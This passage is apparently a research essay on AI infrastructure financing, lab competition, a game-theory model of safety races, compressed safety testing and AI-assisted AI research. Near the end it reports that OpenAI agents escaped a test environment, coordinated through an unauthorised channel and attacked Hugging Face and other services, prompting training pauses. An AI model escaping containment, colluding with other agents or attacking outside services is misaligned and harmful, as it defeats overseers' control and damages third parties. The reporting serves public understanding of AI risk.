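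Suppliers' investments in their own customers are the standard example of circular financing. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech on 16 November 2026 that hyperscalers and GPU makers had put more than $100 billion of equity into AI labs and cloud start-ups. He described the investments as small for the suppliers but critical for the firms that receive them, which will eventually need to replace the money with revenue from paying customers. Richter (2026) reproduces long passages of the speech in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*. A sale that the seller partly funded is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer spending its own revenue, even though the chips and the work they do are real.

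A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price if stated conditions are met. A chipmaker can give a customer a warrant to buy the chipmaker's shares almost for free once the customer has bought enough chips. The customer pays full price for the chips first and gets the shares later. The chipmaker spends no cash, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company.

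A supplier that gives a guarantee promises to cover some of a lender's or landlord's losses if the customer fails to pay. The lender can then charge less interest, because it relies partly on the supplier's credit. Barr said that large firms often guarantee the resale value of GPUs or data centres that smaller firms use as collateral. For example, a neocloud might borrow $1 billion against its GPUs, and the manufacturer might guarantee that the GPUs will be worth at least $400 million in three years. If the neocloud then defaults and the lender can sell the GPUs for only $250 million, the manufacturer pays the $150 million difference.

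A take-or-pay contract obliges a customer to pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it. A data-centre developer can borrow from a bank against the promised payments, build the data centre and repay the loan from the customer's fees. Chipmakers can make similar promises. CoreWeave, which buys NVIDIA's chips, disclosed in a September 2025 filing that NVIDIA had agreed to buy any of CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

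Guarantees and long contracts let a financially strong company support a data centre without borrowing the money itself. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, argues in his slides *Data Centers* (2026) that these arrangements increase borrowing and make the risks harder to see, while hyperscalers keep their flexibility and good credit ratings.

### NVIDIA and OpenAI: from shares to a guarantee

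On 22 September 2025, NVIDIA and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. NVIDIA intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use. That is at most $10 billion per gigawatt, for equipment that Jensen Huang priced at up to $40 billion per gigawatt. The letter did not bind either company to the investment, and NVIDIA warned in a filing that November that the companies might never reach a final agreement.

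In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from NVIDIA and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. The deal replaced an earlier plan between OpenAI and NVIDIA. In March, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company probably could no longer invest $100 billion because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

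By the summer, NVIDIA was offering to back OpenAI's data centre commitments with its own credit. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies were discussing a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio and $350 billion of financing for chips. The deal NVIDIA signed on 17 August was much smaller. According to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026), NVIDIA guaranteed up to $105 billion for leases on the first 4.25 gigawatts and invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the SoftBank-owned developer of the site.

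The guarantee shrank almost entirely because it covers less of the campus. The amount per gigawatt barely changed, from $25 billion in the July proposal to $24.7 billion in the August agreement. NVIDIA can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which at the August rate would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

*Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises the terms in NVIDIA's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An OpenAI affiliate will rent the site from SB Energy. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, if the building is ready for service and meets specified conditions, so NVIDIA does not bear the risk that SB Energy fails to finish construction. The first capacity should open in 2028. The guarantees can last for up to 20 years from the start of the leases, but they can end early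 if OpenAI obtains a high enough credit rating.

NVIDIA may have to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or otherwise misses a required payment. It would generally cover any gap between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers by finding another tenant or selling the site. If the minimum value were $20 billion and SB Energy recovered $14 billion, NVIDIA would pay $6 billion. NVIDIA could instead take over the lease, ask SB Energy to look for a new tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. OpenAI has promised to repay whatever NVIDIA pays SB Energy, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

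News reports differ on what NVIDIA has guaranteed. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, argues that the guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. Cyprus Mail reports that it covers part of the lease and power payments and a minimum value for the site. In practice the two kinds of guarantee are closely connected, because NVIDIA's guarantee is triggered if OpenAI fails to pay, and the amount NVIDIA then owes depends mostly on what the site is worth to another tenant.

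NVIDIA could profit from the deal even if it had to pay the full $105 billion. Huang estimated that the site could bring NVIDIA up to $200 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 72% to 73%, NVIDIA would have about $145 billion left after the cost of making the equipment, $40 billion more than the largest possible payment. But NVIDIA would make this profit only if OpenAI had already bought and paid for most of the equipment. A default soon after the first buildings opened would be much worse for NVIDIA. OpenAI would also be most likely to fail when demand for AI was weak. New tenants would then be scarce, and NVIDIA's other sales might be falling while it still owed suppliers for the components it had reserved.

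Huang denied that the Ohio deal was circular financing, and said that OpenAI could upgrade the site with each new generation of chips. The guarantee differs from an equity investment because NVIDIA gives OpenAI no cash to spend on chips, but NVIDIA is still lending its credit to a customer that will fill the site with NVIDIA chips. Barr calls guarantees on data centres and GPUs an indirect form of circular financing, which seems a fair description of this guarantee.

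### AMD's shares as a conditional discount

AMD gave warrants to OpenAI in October 2025 and to Meta in February 2026. Each company agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent a share. OpenAI earns its first block of shares when it deploys the first gigawatt, and the rest as its purchases grow toward six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last block, according to the company's October 2025 filing.

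At $540 a share, the shares under one full warrant would be worth

160 million × ($540 − $0.01) ≈ $86.4 billion

The same shares were worth $26.3 billion at AMD's closing price of $164.67 on 3 October 2025, the last trading day before the OpenAI announcement. OpenAI could not collect the whole $86.4 billion at a share price of $540, because the last block requires a price of $600. At $600, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion.

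Giving a customer shares is similar to discounting the chips. If a customer pays $120 billion for six gigawatts of AMD equipment and earns shares worth $86 billion, its net cost is $34 billion. US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a reduction in the sale price. The customer earns the shares only if it buys enough chips and AMD's share price gets high enough.

AMD's other shareholders pay for the discount. Each warrant covers a number of shares equal to about 10% of those AMD had when it made the OpenAI deal. If both customers earned every share, the existing owners would keep about five-sixths of the company. They may still be much better off, because the customers get all their shares only if the share price more than triples from its level before the OpenAI deal.

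Warrants do little to help a lab pay for its first gigawatt of chips, because the lab must deploy those chips before it earns any shares. After that, it can sell shares to pay for more chips. Warrants help most when the stock market is optimistic about AI. If AMD's share price collapsed, the discount that warrants effectively give OpenAI on chips would shrink or disappear at a time when OpenAI would probably also find it harder to raise money elsewhere.

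### What the Federal Reserve found

The Federal Reserve first looked closely at how companies finance AI data centres in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The report's main figures cover different groups of companies and partly overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. The seven firms in the table are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle.

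| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New debt in 2026, to October | Over $680 billion | Borrowing for advanced computing |
| Public debt outstanding | Over $1.1 trillion | Advanced computing, without private loans |
| Debt on balance sheets | About $800 billion | The seven firms |
| Leases signed but not started | Over $1 trillion | The seven firms |
| Guarantees and contract commitments | Over $2 trillion | The seven firms |
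| Bank exposure | Close to $1 trillion | The largest US banks' links to the sector |

Companies issued $130 billion of this kind of debt in all of 2023. Advanced computing's share of the debt issued by non-financial companies with good credit ratings rose from less than 6% that year to about 31% in 2026. Hyperscalers had borrowed relatively little before 2026 because their businesses generated so much cash, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

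Press accounts differ on what the $3 trillion figure covers. Lichtenberg and Barr use it for leases, guarantees and contracts alone, while Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, also counts debt. The separate figures support the definition without debt, and adding about $800 billion of debt gives the $3.8 trillion in the headline of The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026).

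The $3 trillion is not equivalent to $3 trillion of debt. It adds up payments due over many years without discounting them to today's value. For example, a lease that costs $5 billion a year for 20 years counts as $100 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth about $57 billion now. The total also includes the most that firms could owe under their guarantees, much of which they may never have to pay. But it leaves out the obligations of labs, neoclouds and data-centre developers, the firms most likely to run short of money.

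These arrangements could protect the rest of the financial system, because large technology firms would absorb some of the smaller firms' losses. But the Federal Reserve also warned that the large firms may be exposed to much more risk than their balance sheets show. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold much of the riskier debt, and it is hard to trace who would bear the losses. In August, *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) had already criticised how little the Federal Reserve knew about this.

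Concern about AI has spread quickly among investors. In small surveys by the New York Fed, about 20 of 23 market contacts (87%) named AI as a major risk to financial stability in September and October, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring.

Federal Reserve officials disagree about how worried to be about the borrowing. CNews' *ФРС США* (2026), relaying Reuters, quotes Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, as seeing some signs of a repeat of the mortgage boom that preceded the 2008 crisis. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, did not see a bubble, because the borrowers were highly profitable companies. His argument is strong for Microsoft or Alphabet but much weaker for the smaller firms that need guarantees.

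### Does this money bring compute forward?

Financial help from chipmakers probably makes little difference to hyperscalers, which can pay for most data centres from their profits and borrow cheaply for the rest. Hindustan Times' 2025 article *How America's AI boom is squeezing the rest of the economy* argues that big technology firms were so determined to build AI infrastructure that higher interest rates hardly deterred them. If so, slightly cheaper financing would not make them build much faster.

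OpenAI's 2026 funding round suggests that labs can also replace one investor with another. NVIDIA invested $30 billion instead of the $100 billion it had once proposed, but further investors joined, and the round closed on 31 March with $122 billion of committed capital. The two plans covered different periods, so this does not prove that NVIDIA's money was unnecessary. Much of the replacement money also came from a supplier, since Amazon, the largest new investor, sells computing power to OpenAI.

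The case that chipmakers help companies get compute sooner is strongest for those with weak credit. Barr said that the cost of capital had risen significantly in recent months for the firms that depend most on outside money, and that they were turning to loans backed by assets such as GPUs. Some lenders have become reluctant to take on more AI risk and some companies have shelved bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. A guarantee from NVIDIA can get these borrowers loans they would otherwise be refused. The guarantees in the Ohio agreement can end once OpenAI's credit rating is good enough, which suggests they were needed because its credit was weak.

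Even then, financing speeds up AI only if it pays for something that would not otherwise exist. Shortages of memory and advanced wafers limit the supply of chips until at least early 2028, so until then better financing mostly helps one buyer get chips that another would have used. Financing can add more to the supply of buildings and power than to the supply of chips. The Ohio site opens in 2028, when the chip shortage may be easing, and SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation for it.

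Supplier finance still has a fairly modest effect on the industry as a whole. Even if nobody would have built the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio without NVIDIA's guarantee, the site would bring NVIDIA up to $200 billion over several years, or about 27% of the revenue its forecasts imply for fiscal 2028 alone. The effect on OpenAI is much larger, because the site accounts for more than a quarter of the 16 gigawatts OpenAI may buy from NVIDIA by 2030. Supplier finance therefore probably affects which labs have the most compute more than it affects the total amount.

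This could change if lenders follow NVIDIA's example. Shortly before the Ohio deal, NVIDIA joined six large financial institutions, including the investment company BlackRock, to set up programmes intended to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. That is more than two-thirds of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. The programmes could pay for a lot of new capacity if they reached people who would not otherwise have invested in AI, but they might just attract money that would have gone into other data-centre bonds.

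### How a crash could slow progress

Borrowing can get data centres built sooner, but it also makes a sudden stop more likely. In December 2025, the investor Howard Marks warned that companies might build too many data centres and that some owners could go bankrupt, according to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025). The article also described the risk that lenders may no longer want to provide new loans when developers' three-to-five-year loans come due. According to iAfrica, the credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that mature between 2027 and 2029.

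Advait Arun, a researcher at the Center for Public Enterprise, sees this mismatch between long-lived projects and shorter loans as a basic weakness of data-centre finance. A data centre could have a sound long-term business and still fail because its loan comes due in a bad year. PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026) revisits his argument that the whole arrangement is fragile.

Barr worries more about hedge funds that have borrowed heavily to invest in shares than about direct losses on AI debt, because he considers the amount of that debt still limited. If AI shares fell sharply, the funds might have to sell quickly to repay their lenders, which would push prices down further and force more sales. Share prices affect AI companies because OpenAI, for example, raises money by selling shares and earns its AMD warrant only if AMD's shares do well. A stock-market crash could therefore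 reduce spending on compute even if customers still wanted AI.

If spending on frontier training stayed flat for a year, the usual gains in chips' price-performance would still let training compute grow about 1.5x, instead of 5x. With software progress unchanged at 3x a year, effective compute would grow 4.5x instead of 15x. By this rough calculation, progress might slow to about 55% of its usual rate on a logarithmic scale.

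The true slowdown could be larger, because software progress depends partly on experiments and would probably slow too, and because a severe crash would cut spending rather than hold it flat. It could also be smaller, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. Bankrupt owners might rent or sell them cheaply, and a lab with fewer customers could use its spare capacity for research. Universities and small labs might run more experiments than before.

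A crash would also hurt some labs more than others. Google can keep paying for research from its advertising profits, while OpenAI depends far more on outside investors. The largest technology companies would probably gain ground on independent labs, even as frontier AI development slowed overall.

### Is this the telecoms boom again?

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to build fibre-optic networks because they expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Many of the companies failed after 2000. Traffic kept growing, but some of the new cables, known as "dark fibre", stayed unused for years.

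The AI boom has probably already passed the telecoms boom in size. US telecoms companies' capital spending reached $120 billion in 2000, or about 1.2% of GDP, according to Smith's *Will data centers crash the economy?* (2025). Smith judged that data-centre spending had reached about the same level by August 2025, and it has grown quickly since. The Brookings podcast episode *The $10 trillion question* presents a paper by Van Nieuwerburgh that projects $10.3 trillion of spending between 2025 and 2032. This would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than in the railway, highway or telecoms booms, but most of that spending has not happened yet.

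The Federal Reserve compared the hyperscalers' total investment and borrowing since 2020 with the telecoms cycle that began in 1995. Barr said the hyperscalers had not yet passed the telecoms firms but might do so soon. This does not necessarily contradict the other figures, because the comparison covers only the hyperscalers and includes years before AI spending took off.

The borrowers are also different. Many of the telecoms companies that failed were young, with large debts and little revenue. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had huge profits before the AI boom and can survive some bad investments. OpenAI, the neoclouds and the data-centre developers look more like the telecoms start-ups, although the labs' revenue has grown very quickly. The safest and riskiest firms now have so many contracts with each other that the strength of one group does not show how safe the boom is overall.

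Suppliers also financed their customers during the telecoms boom. By 2000 Lucent, an American maker of network equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, close to a quarter of its yearly revenue. Winstar, one of the customers it financed, went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent's sales collapsed as other telecoms companies stopped buying. NVIDIA's promises are at least as large relative to its revenue, since its Ohio guarantee alone equals about 23% of yearly revenue at the latest quarter's rate.

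But NVIDIA can afford losses far better than Lucent could. The entire Ohio guarantee equals about four quarters of NVIDIA's payments to shareholders at the latest rate, and NVIDIA would have to pay only if OpenAI defaulted after its leases began. This deal alone probably won't make NVIDIA end up like Lucent, though several large customers could fail together.

Demand for AI computing looks much stronger than demand for fibre did. NVIDIA says cloud providers are using all its chips and that rents for older ones have risen, and the memory shortage is consistent with this. But high use today does not show that users will pay enough to cover the cost of data centres that open in 2028, especially if investors are funding some of the current demand.

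The most important difference for AI progress is how quickly the equipment ages. Fibre can last for decades, so later companies could buy unused cables cheaply and build new services on them. GPUs make up most of a data centre's cost, and Barr warned that newer technology may soon overtake them. After an AI crash, the buildings and power lines would remain useful in many places, but much of the money would have gone into chips that would be far behind the frontier within a few years.

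The Irish Times points out that the internet kept developing after the telecoms crash, as railways did after many of their builders went bankrupt. Everyday AI would probably also keep developing after a crash, because companies could keep running existing models on existing chips. Frontier progress is more vulnerable. Internet traffic could grow for years on cables already laid, but frontier labs have relied on several times more compute every year, and ageing chips could not provide that for long.

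## Do new models from OpenAI and its rivals make everyone move faster?

Investors keep funding larger budgets partly because labs keep releasing better models. Each release also puts pressure on other labs, which often respond within weeks, but mostly by launching work they already had under way. Releases therefore speed up product launches more clearly than research. Labs are also using their own models to help build the next ones. This may now speed up development more than releases do, though the acceleration probably isn't self-sustaining yet.

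### Why a release might speed up other labs

A release can show that an idea works. Suppose a lab gives a new method a 20% chance of success, and a full test costs $50 million. The expected cost per success is $250 million, so the lab might choose a safer project. If a rival's model raises the lab's estimate to 80%, the expected cost falls to about $63 million, even if the rival explains nothing about its method.

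A release can also threaten to take customers from other companies, which gives those companies a reason to launch sooner and to move staff onto competing products. Moving staff can slow research if they were working on something more important in the long run.

A company's rivals can also use its new model to write code, and can collect its answers as training data. A popular model also attracts money, some of which goes to competitors, because investors and managers become more confident in the whole market.

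To judge how much difference a release made, we need to know what its rivals would have done anyway.

### ChatGPT brought products forward

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's management soon declared a "code red", according to a New York Times report summarised in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disrupted many groups' plans, and Google moved teams onto new AI products ahead of a conference in May 2023. The company feared that people would ask a chatbot instead of using its search engine (SiliconANGLE, 2022).

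Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Competition from ChatGPT pushed Google to launch Bard, but Google could already build it, because Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had first presented in 2021.

The effect on the frontier is much harder to see. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, by Epoch AI's count, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Google had by then worked urgently for more than a year without taking the lead.

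ChatGPT probably affected budgets more than research plans. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023). It had backed OpenAI since 2019, so it might have invested again without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's millions of users made a much larger sum easier to justify.

### Did o1 give rivals the idea of reasoning models?

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. Rivals learned that the approach worked. But OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning from users and published few details of the training, so rivals had to work out their own methods.

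DeepSeek released a preview of its R1 reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google followed with an experimental reasoning version of Gemini in December. That is very little time to start a research programme from nothing. In February 2024, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. In July, Google DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to reach silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

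The timing of the general speed-up also makes it hard to attribute all of it to o1. The index's speed-up dates from around April 2024, five months before o1-preview, although Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. Either date could be wrong by several months, because each rests on few models. But if April is roughly right, labs' models were already improving faster before OpenAI showed what reasoning models could do.

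o1 probably made rivals more willing to spend heavily on an approach they were already exploring. It seems reasonable to guess that this saved them months, not years.

### DeepSeek-R1 gave away the method

DeepSeek released the full R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025, meaning anyone could download its parameters. It also published the training method. Other labs could therefore do much more with R1 than with o1, including modifying it or training their own models on its output. DeepSeek itself used about 800,000 examples curated with R1 to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

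Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to DeepSeek's R1 on 27 January by saying that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, but R1 could have changed that date by only a few days. OpenAI had announced o3-mini on 20 December and had said it would arrive around the end of January.

Investors reacted more strongly. NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion of market value on 27 January, because R1's low reported training cost made them doubt that labs would need so many chips. The four largest hyperscalers still spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment that year. R1 may have made some managers more anxious to stay ahead, but there is no good way to separate any spending this caused from what they had already planned.

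R1's clearest effect was on labs without a reasoning method of their own, since they no longer had to discover one.

### How quickly does the lead change?

Epoch AI counts 17 models that led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days.

Any rise in the top score counts as a change of lead, even when a lab beats its own model, so a change every seven weeks doesn't mean that labs overtake each other that often. Of the five longest leads after GPT-4's, three ended with another OpenAI release. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and GPT-5 led for 61 days until GPT-5 Pro came out.

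Many of the changes in the lead are also tiny. The top score rises 14 points a year and the lead changes every seven weeks, so each new leader adds about 2 points on average. Some leads are small enough to reverse when Epoch refits its index. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in July but 0.8 points behind by September.

The short leads are good evidence that several labs are close together, which was not true in 2023, but weaker evidence that competition speeds up progress. Frequent small releases keep rivals responding, but they can add up to the same progress as a few large ones.

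Open-weight models are only slightly further behind. From January to late May 2026, the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, compared with three months in an earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher than the leading model, the lag is six months.

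The longer figure fits the rest of the data better. The average gap was 8 points, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly seven months to advance that far. Even this may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and closed labs don't always release their best models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

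A lab that spends heavily on a new model can therefore expect a clear advantage over free alternatives for only about half a year. It must earn back much of its investment in that time or release something better. This gives labs a strong commercial reason to hurry, whether or not they believe they are in a race to build a uniquely powerful AI.

### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which developers can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

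A large µ means that skill usually decides the race. With a small µ, a team can win by skimping on safety.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se, so the benefit of the cut is εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so its cost is ε/n. The two are equal when

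s = µ/(en)

If this is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Extra rivals reduce s because they make each team less likely to win, and a team that loses can't cause the disaster. Each new rival therefore reduces the harm a team can expect from cutting safety, while the benefit stays the same.

Now suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stayed behind. Staying behind is better as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster.

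In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three versions when µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
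| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing the scores is dangerous because teams can see when the race is close. Two teams that know nothing choose complete safety, since a small cut in safety would not be worth the risk on average. Once they know the scores, a team with a narrow lead has to cut safety to keep it. Narrow leads are more common when there are more teams. With µ = 2, the average gap between the best two falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

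Adding rivals doesn't always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take chances in this version, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The percentages are not forecasts, because several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. The model's race ends once one lab wins, while real labs have lost and regained the lead many times. Losing one round matters less when another follows soon, which should weaken the incentive to cut safety. But repeated rounds also let each lab see which safety shortcuts its rivals took without consequences and copy them.

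The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But some safety work makes a product better, since customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, and a lab in third place could still release a dangerous model. Real teams also don't know their own value of s, because nobody can say how much another week of testing would reduce the risk.

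Public benchmark rankings give labs the kind of knowledge that increases risk in the model. But the rankings also help governments and independent researchers notice dangerous capabilities. The model includes no outsiders who could respond, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that labs should keep their capabilities secret.

### Have labs cut the time for safety tests?

The best-known evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, which Semafor covered in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to The Decoder, a former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are earlier versions of a model that the company then continues to develop.

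OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

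That framework contains some of the most direct evidence that competition can affect safety. In it, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, the rule allows a rival's lower standards to lead OpenAI to lower its own, much as in the race model.

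Outside testers have often had only a week or two with a new model before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing dates from company documents and METR's reports. METR received its first version of OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before the release in August 2025, and spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that autumn. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and the UK's AI Security Institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch.

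These dates don't show a steady decline, and they leave out testing inside the companies. A short test may be enough for a small upgrade if the lab tested the previous version well. But a lab that wants to release a new model every few months can't spend six months testing each one unless it lets finished models wait.

Outside testers may get good access even when they have little time. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

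### When AI helps to build AI

A lab can speed up without a rival's release if its own models can do part of the research. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on this in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, compiles many of them.

OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase is a measure of how quickly OpenAI's staff adopted the tools, but not of how much they achieved with them.

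Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff surveyed for Claude Mythos Preview's system card estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

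These are all company claims, and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4x to 2x, well below Anthropic's estimate of 4x.

Large gains in coding speed can also produce much smaller gains in research speed. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project speeds up only 1.6x. Much of the other half may be spent waiting for experiments to run. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its own rate of progress. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at the company is close to a doubling, but it is too uncertain to show whether one has occurred.

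Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether this help could become self-sustaining, so that AI progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. Better AI raises research effort, more effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. The process accelerates on its own if

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

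Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. It sets the effect of algorithms on AI at 6.5, meaning that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The remaining term must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra index point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

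The researchers estimate that the true gain is about 9% per point. They assume that productivity rose fourfold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. They think even fourfold is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to keep growing as models improve.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. If they become 10x more efficient each year, which is Epoch's best guess for all training, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3). The threshold then falls to about 7% a point, and the estimated 9% would be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster, given OpenAI's 100-fold figure, which would raise the threshold again. Because the data are so poor, the result is at best weak evidence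 that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

Even below the threshold, AI assistance can speed up progress, but progress can't keep accelerating without more people or more compute. The paper also warns that AI might become very good at improving benchmark scores while its broader abilities improve more slowly. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

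If AI models become useful enough in AI research, labs will also have more reason to keep their best models to themselves. A lab can use a new model in its own research for months before it sells access to anyone. During that time, rivals can't copy the model, learn from its answers or even find out that its methods work.

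## Can AI firms slow the pace, and what happened when they tried?

AI firms can slow their own work, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did. Their pauses lasted from under two weeks to about two months, while other research continued. The companies used the time to fix weak security. But the pauses were too short to show up in any public measure of AI progress, and no agreement yet requires rivals to slow down together.

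### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents at the end of the month. The table lists the main pauses that followed.

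| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
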